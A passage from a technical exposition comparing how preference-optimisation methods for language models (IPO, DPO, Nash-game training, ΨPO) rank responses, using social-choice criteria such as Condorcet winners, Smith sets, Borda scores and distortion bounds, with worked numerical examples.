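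The failure is less serious when μ rarely produces weak responses. If the third response makes up 1% of μ, the construction has only 50.25% of raters preferring the winner to each rival, so IPO gets a near-tie wrong. In general, suppose a share of at least 1/2 + m of raters prefers the Condorcet winner to each rival, and let R be the share of μ that goes to responses other than the winner and one particular rival. The winner's average win rate then exceeds that rival's by at least

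m − R/2.

IPO therefore ranks the winner above the rival whenever R is less than 2m. If the winner is preferred to every other response 55% of the time, this holds if μ produces the winner more than 90% of the time.

This also shows why the first criterion can be met when μ can depend on the preferences. If μ almost always produces the Condorcet winner, the winner's average win rate is close to one half. Every other response is compared mostly with the winner, so its average win rate is below one half.

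For the Smith set, a suitable μ puts nearly all its weight on a mixture of the set's members that every member beats or ties. Such a mixture always exists, but it is not necessarily the Nash equilibrium. Suppose three responses form a cycle of 51% preferences. A fourth loses to two of them every time but beats the third 51% of the time, which places it in the Smith set. A fifth gets 49% of the vote against each of the other four, so it is outside the set. The equilibrium mixes the first three equally. Against that mixture, the fourth response wins 17% of the time and the fifth wins 49%, so IPO would rank the fifth above the fourth.

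Chen and colleagues point out that good models and human writers tend to produce better responses more often, so a helpful μ is plausible. But choosing it requires knowing a good deal about the preferences, and they leave estimating preferences and choosing μ together to future work. Online IPO does something similar without a separate estimate, because its own policy serves as μ.

No choice of μ can guarantee the full ranking. Consider four responses with these preferences:

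| Share of raters who prefer | to b | to c | to d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60% | 70% | 55% |
| b | | 95% | 80% |
| c | | | 55% |

The majority ranking is a, b, c, d. IPO puts a above b only if those two together make up more than 71% of μ, and c above d only if a and b make up less than 25%, so it cannot reproduce the majority ranking under any μ.

This problem does not arise when preferences are strongly transitive. A higher-ranked response is then at least as likely as a lower-ranked one to beat any given opponent, so its average win rate is at least as high, whatever μ is. Chen and colleagues proved that IPO preserves the ranking for every μ under this condition. DPO's finite optimum puts responses in the same order as IPO's, so these ranking results also apply to DPO.

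Even when μ cannot change the order, it can change how strongly IPO favours the best response. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a to b, and practically everyone prefers both to c. Comparisons with c then don't show which of a and b is better. The win rates of a and b differ by 0.1(1 − μ(c)), which is 0.067 if c makes up a third of the samples and 0.1 if c never appears. Chen and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain conditions on the preferences, shifting μ towards highly ranked responses widens the gap between two responses. They also showed that DPO's solution is the same for every μ if and only if preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly. In this example, DPO's gap would not change.

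### Other payoffs in the game

In ΨPO, the choice of Ψ can change which response the objective favours against a fixed μ. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, studied how much this choice matters in the Nash game. In their version, the first player receives Ψ(p(y ≻ y')), the second player tries to minimise it, and there is no KL penalty. They assume no two different responses tie and let Ψ be any function, even one that sometimes decreases.

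| Property of the first player's equilibrium policy | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Always plays the Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2 |
| Also mixes responses if there is no Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) |
| Only plays responses in the Smith set | Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) |

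Each condition is both necessary and sufficient. The last two rows assume that Ψ is continuous at 1/2.

The first condition depends only on whether each preference is above or below one half, not on how far. If a Condorcet winner exists, the first player can guarantee a payoff of at least Ψ(1/2) by always playing it. Any other policy sometimes plays a response that loses to the winner, so an opponent who always plays the winner keeps that policy's payoff below Ψ(1/2).

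The equality in the last row makes the game symmetric: swapping the players reverses the sign of each payoff, measured relative to Ψ(1/2). The identity satisfies the equality because t + (1 − t) = 1. The log-odds satisfy it too, because the log-odds of t and 1 − t sum to zero, but they are infinite at t = 0 and t = 1, so the theorem does not apply there. Away from those extremes, the log-odds version of the game has the same guarantees as the ordinary one. In the example with A, B and C, the equilibrium in both versions is to always play A. Against a uniform μ, both the log-odds and the identity favour B.

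When the game is not symmetric, an equilibrium policy can choose responses outside the Smith set. Suppose Ψ(t) = t², which satisfies the first two conditions but not the third, and there are two groups of three responses. Within each group, 90% of raters prefer each response to the next in a cycle, and 55% prefer any response in the first group to any in the second, so the first group is the Smith set. The first player then has an equilibrium policy that chooses responses from the second group 26% of the time.

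This matters in practice because a preference model's error can be treated as a distortion Ψ of the true preference. Shi and colleagues point out that if the model predicts every majority correctly, the equilibrium will still pick the Condorcet winner, however wrong the model's probabilities are. They also warn that several preference models in use do not guarantee that p(y ≻ y') and p(y' ≻ y) sum to one, and that a policy trained on such a model may choose responses outside the Smith set. The fragile consensus that Ahmed and colleagues described can still arise when a majority is narrow. With a KL penalty, the sizes of the probabilities matter again, as they did for A and B at τ = 1.

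Shi and colleagues also proved an impossibility result for policies that are meant to reflect disagreement. If 51% of raters prefer one of two responses, the unpenalised game always plays that response. Some researchers would rather have a policy that plays it 51% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, this preference-matching policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). The theorem considers payoffs that

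- are the same constant whenever both players give the same response, and
- otherwise depend smoothly on the ratio of the two responses' target probabilities, in a way that does not change with the target or the number of responses.

No such payoff makes the target policy the unique equilibrium for every possible target. This result covers any smooth Ψ, because Bradley-Terry preferences depend only on that ratio.

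The theorem relies heavily on these restrictions. Shi and colleagues note that matching becomes possible if the payoff can depend on n, the number of responses. Let π⋆ be the target policy and set the payoff to −π⋆(y')/π⋆(y) when the responses differ and n − 1 when they are the same. Against any response y', the matching response adds (n − 1)π⋆(y') to the target policy's expected payoff and the other responses subtract the same amount, so the total is zero. For a language model, however, n is extremely large and usually unknown.

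Adding a KL penalty is another way around the theorem. With log-odds payoffs and Bradley-Terry preferences, the regularised equilibrium is proportional to πref(y) exp(r(y)/τ). At τ = 1 with a uniform reference policy, this is the preference-matching policy. That choice is impractical for language models, because their reference policies are far from uniform and a uniform one would mostly produce gibberish. But it shows that the obstacle comes from leaving out the penalty, not from game-theoretic training itself.

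### Judging by average utility

Majority criteria ignore how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare methods by how well they serve users on average. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between two responses by a personal Bradley-Terry model:

probability of choosing y over y' = σ(k(u(y) − u(y'))).

The number k measures how reliably users choose the response they like more. Their choices are noisy when k is small and nearly always match their preferences when k is large. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method finds, given unlimited comparisons. The best possible distortion is 1.

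No method can reach 1 in general if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose k = 5, and 10% of users get a utility of 1 from response a and 0 from b. The other 90% get 0 from a and 0.045 from b. The first group chooses a in 99.3% of comparisons, while the second chooses b in only 55.6%. Overall, b wins 50.1% of comparisons, although average utility is 0.1 for a and about 0.04 for b. IPO and the Nash game both favour b, and no method can detect the mistake from the comparisons alone.

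Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of any method in this setting is at least

D(k) = (k/2)(1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)),

which is about 1.08 at k = 1, 2.53 at k = 5 and 5.00 at k = 10. Noisy choices help here because their probabilities carry information about how much users care.

The Nash equilibrium achieves this bound. The reason is an inequality that holds for any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1:

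σ(k(u − v)) − 1/2 ≥ c u − (k/4) v, where c = σ(k) − 1/2.

Let U be average utility, and average the inequality over users and over responses from the equilibrium policy π. For any response y, this gives

p(y ≻ π) − 1/2 ≥ c U(y) − (k/4) U(π).

No response beats the equilibrium more than half the time, so the left side is at most zero. Therefore U(y) ≤ (k/(4c)) U(π), where k/(4c) = D(k).

A Borda winner has a weaker guarantee. Swapping the roles of u and v gives a matching upper bound on the win rate. The Borda winner beats μ at least half the time, so the two bounds together limit its distortion to D(k)², or about 6.4 at k = 5. Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst-case distortion of a Borda count lies between roughly k and a multiple of k², while for the Nash equilibrium it is roughly k/2. The Borda bound also applies to IPO and DPO when regularisation is so weak that they always choose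 the response with the highest average win rate.

The difference can become much larger when the policy has to stay near a reference. Gölz and colleagues fix a limit on the KL divergence and compare each method with the best policy within that limit. The Nash policy's distortion is still roughly k/2, regardless of how the dataset's pairs were chosen. The distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with k, and it has no bound that depends only on k if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

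IPO may avoid the exponential growth. Its objective is a plain average of win rates, so the argument for the Borda winner also applies under a KL limit if the comparisons come from the reference policy. The distortion is then again at most D(k)². DPO instead maximises fitted rewards, which can greatly magnify small differences between win rates near 0 or 1. This advantage is potentially a better reason to choose IPO than the overfitting argument, since it would hold even with unlimited data. However, the D(k)² bound describes only the worst case, and it fails if μ produces responses much better than any the policy can reach within the KL limit.

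Distortion also depends on what one assumes about users. The worst cases involve a small group that cares intensely and a large group that barely cares, a split that may be rare for everyday requests. The measure also treats one person's utility of 0.5 as equal to another's, which cannot be confirmed from comparison data.

### Reasons to prefer the Borda answer

The Nash answer can be worse in some cases despite its lower worst-case distortion. In the example with A, B and C, suppose each rater has a fixed ranking. 55% rank A first and 45% rank it last, and 95% of each group prefer B to C. About 43% of raters then rank B first, and almost everyone else ranks it second. If a first choice is worth 1, a second choice 0.5 and a last choice 0, the average utilities are 0.70 for B, 0.55 for A and 0.25 for C. B remains better than A as long as a second choice is worth more than about 0.22. The Nash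 game without a penalty always gives A, which 45% of raters like least, whereas IPO favours the broadly acceptable B.

The two rules would agree if the probability of choosing one response over another increased linearly with the difference in their utilities. Gölz and colleagues note that one could then recover average utility from votes. A response's average win rate would equal a constant plus a multiple of its average utility, so IPO would rank responses by average utility. The response with the highest average utility would also be the Condorcet winner.

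Borda scores also respond more predictably to new support. Chen and colleagues proved that if more raters prefer y to y' and nothing else changes, IPO never lowers the probability of y relative to y'. IPO also raises the probability of y, since y's win rate rises, the win rate of y' falls and the others stay the same.

The Nash equilibrium can instead play a response less often when support for it rises. Take a cycle in which 60% of raters prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer c to a. Without a penalty, the equilibrium plays each response a third of the time. If support for a over b rises to 90%, the equilibrium plays a only 17% of the time and c 67% of the time, because b, the response that beats c, now loses heavily to a. With the same change in support, IPO at τ = 0.1, with a uniform μ and reference, raises a from 33% to 67%. The equilibrium of the regularised game at τ = 0.1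 also raises a, but only to 39%.

Chen and colleagues also proved that if IPO would learn the same policy from each of two groups of raters, it would also learn that policy from their combined preferences. The regularised Nash equilibrium has this property too, so the property does not favour Borda. A policy that satisfies the fixed-point condition for each group's preferences also satisfies it for their average.

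The main objection to the Borda answer is that it depends on μ. In the example, comparisons with C are useful because they show that most of A's supporters find B acceptable. But C's influence depends on how often μ produces it, which may have nothing to do with what raters want. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's observation that a language model's outputs lie in a vast, structured space and that the model changes as researchers collect data.

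If a model has one wording each for A and B but ten for C, and μ samples all twelve equally often, C makes up 83% of the samples. B's lead over A in average win rate then grows from 0.10 to 0.325, although no rater has changed their mind. A remains the Condorcet winner however many wordings C has. An engineer who wants the Borda answer should therefore choose μ deliberately, for example by sampling evenly across distinct answers instead of across wordings.
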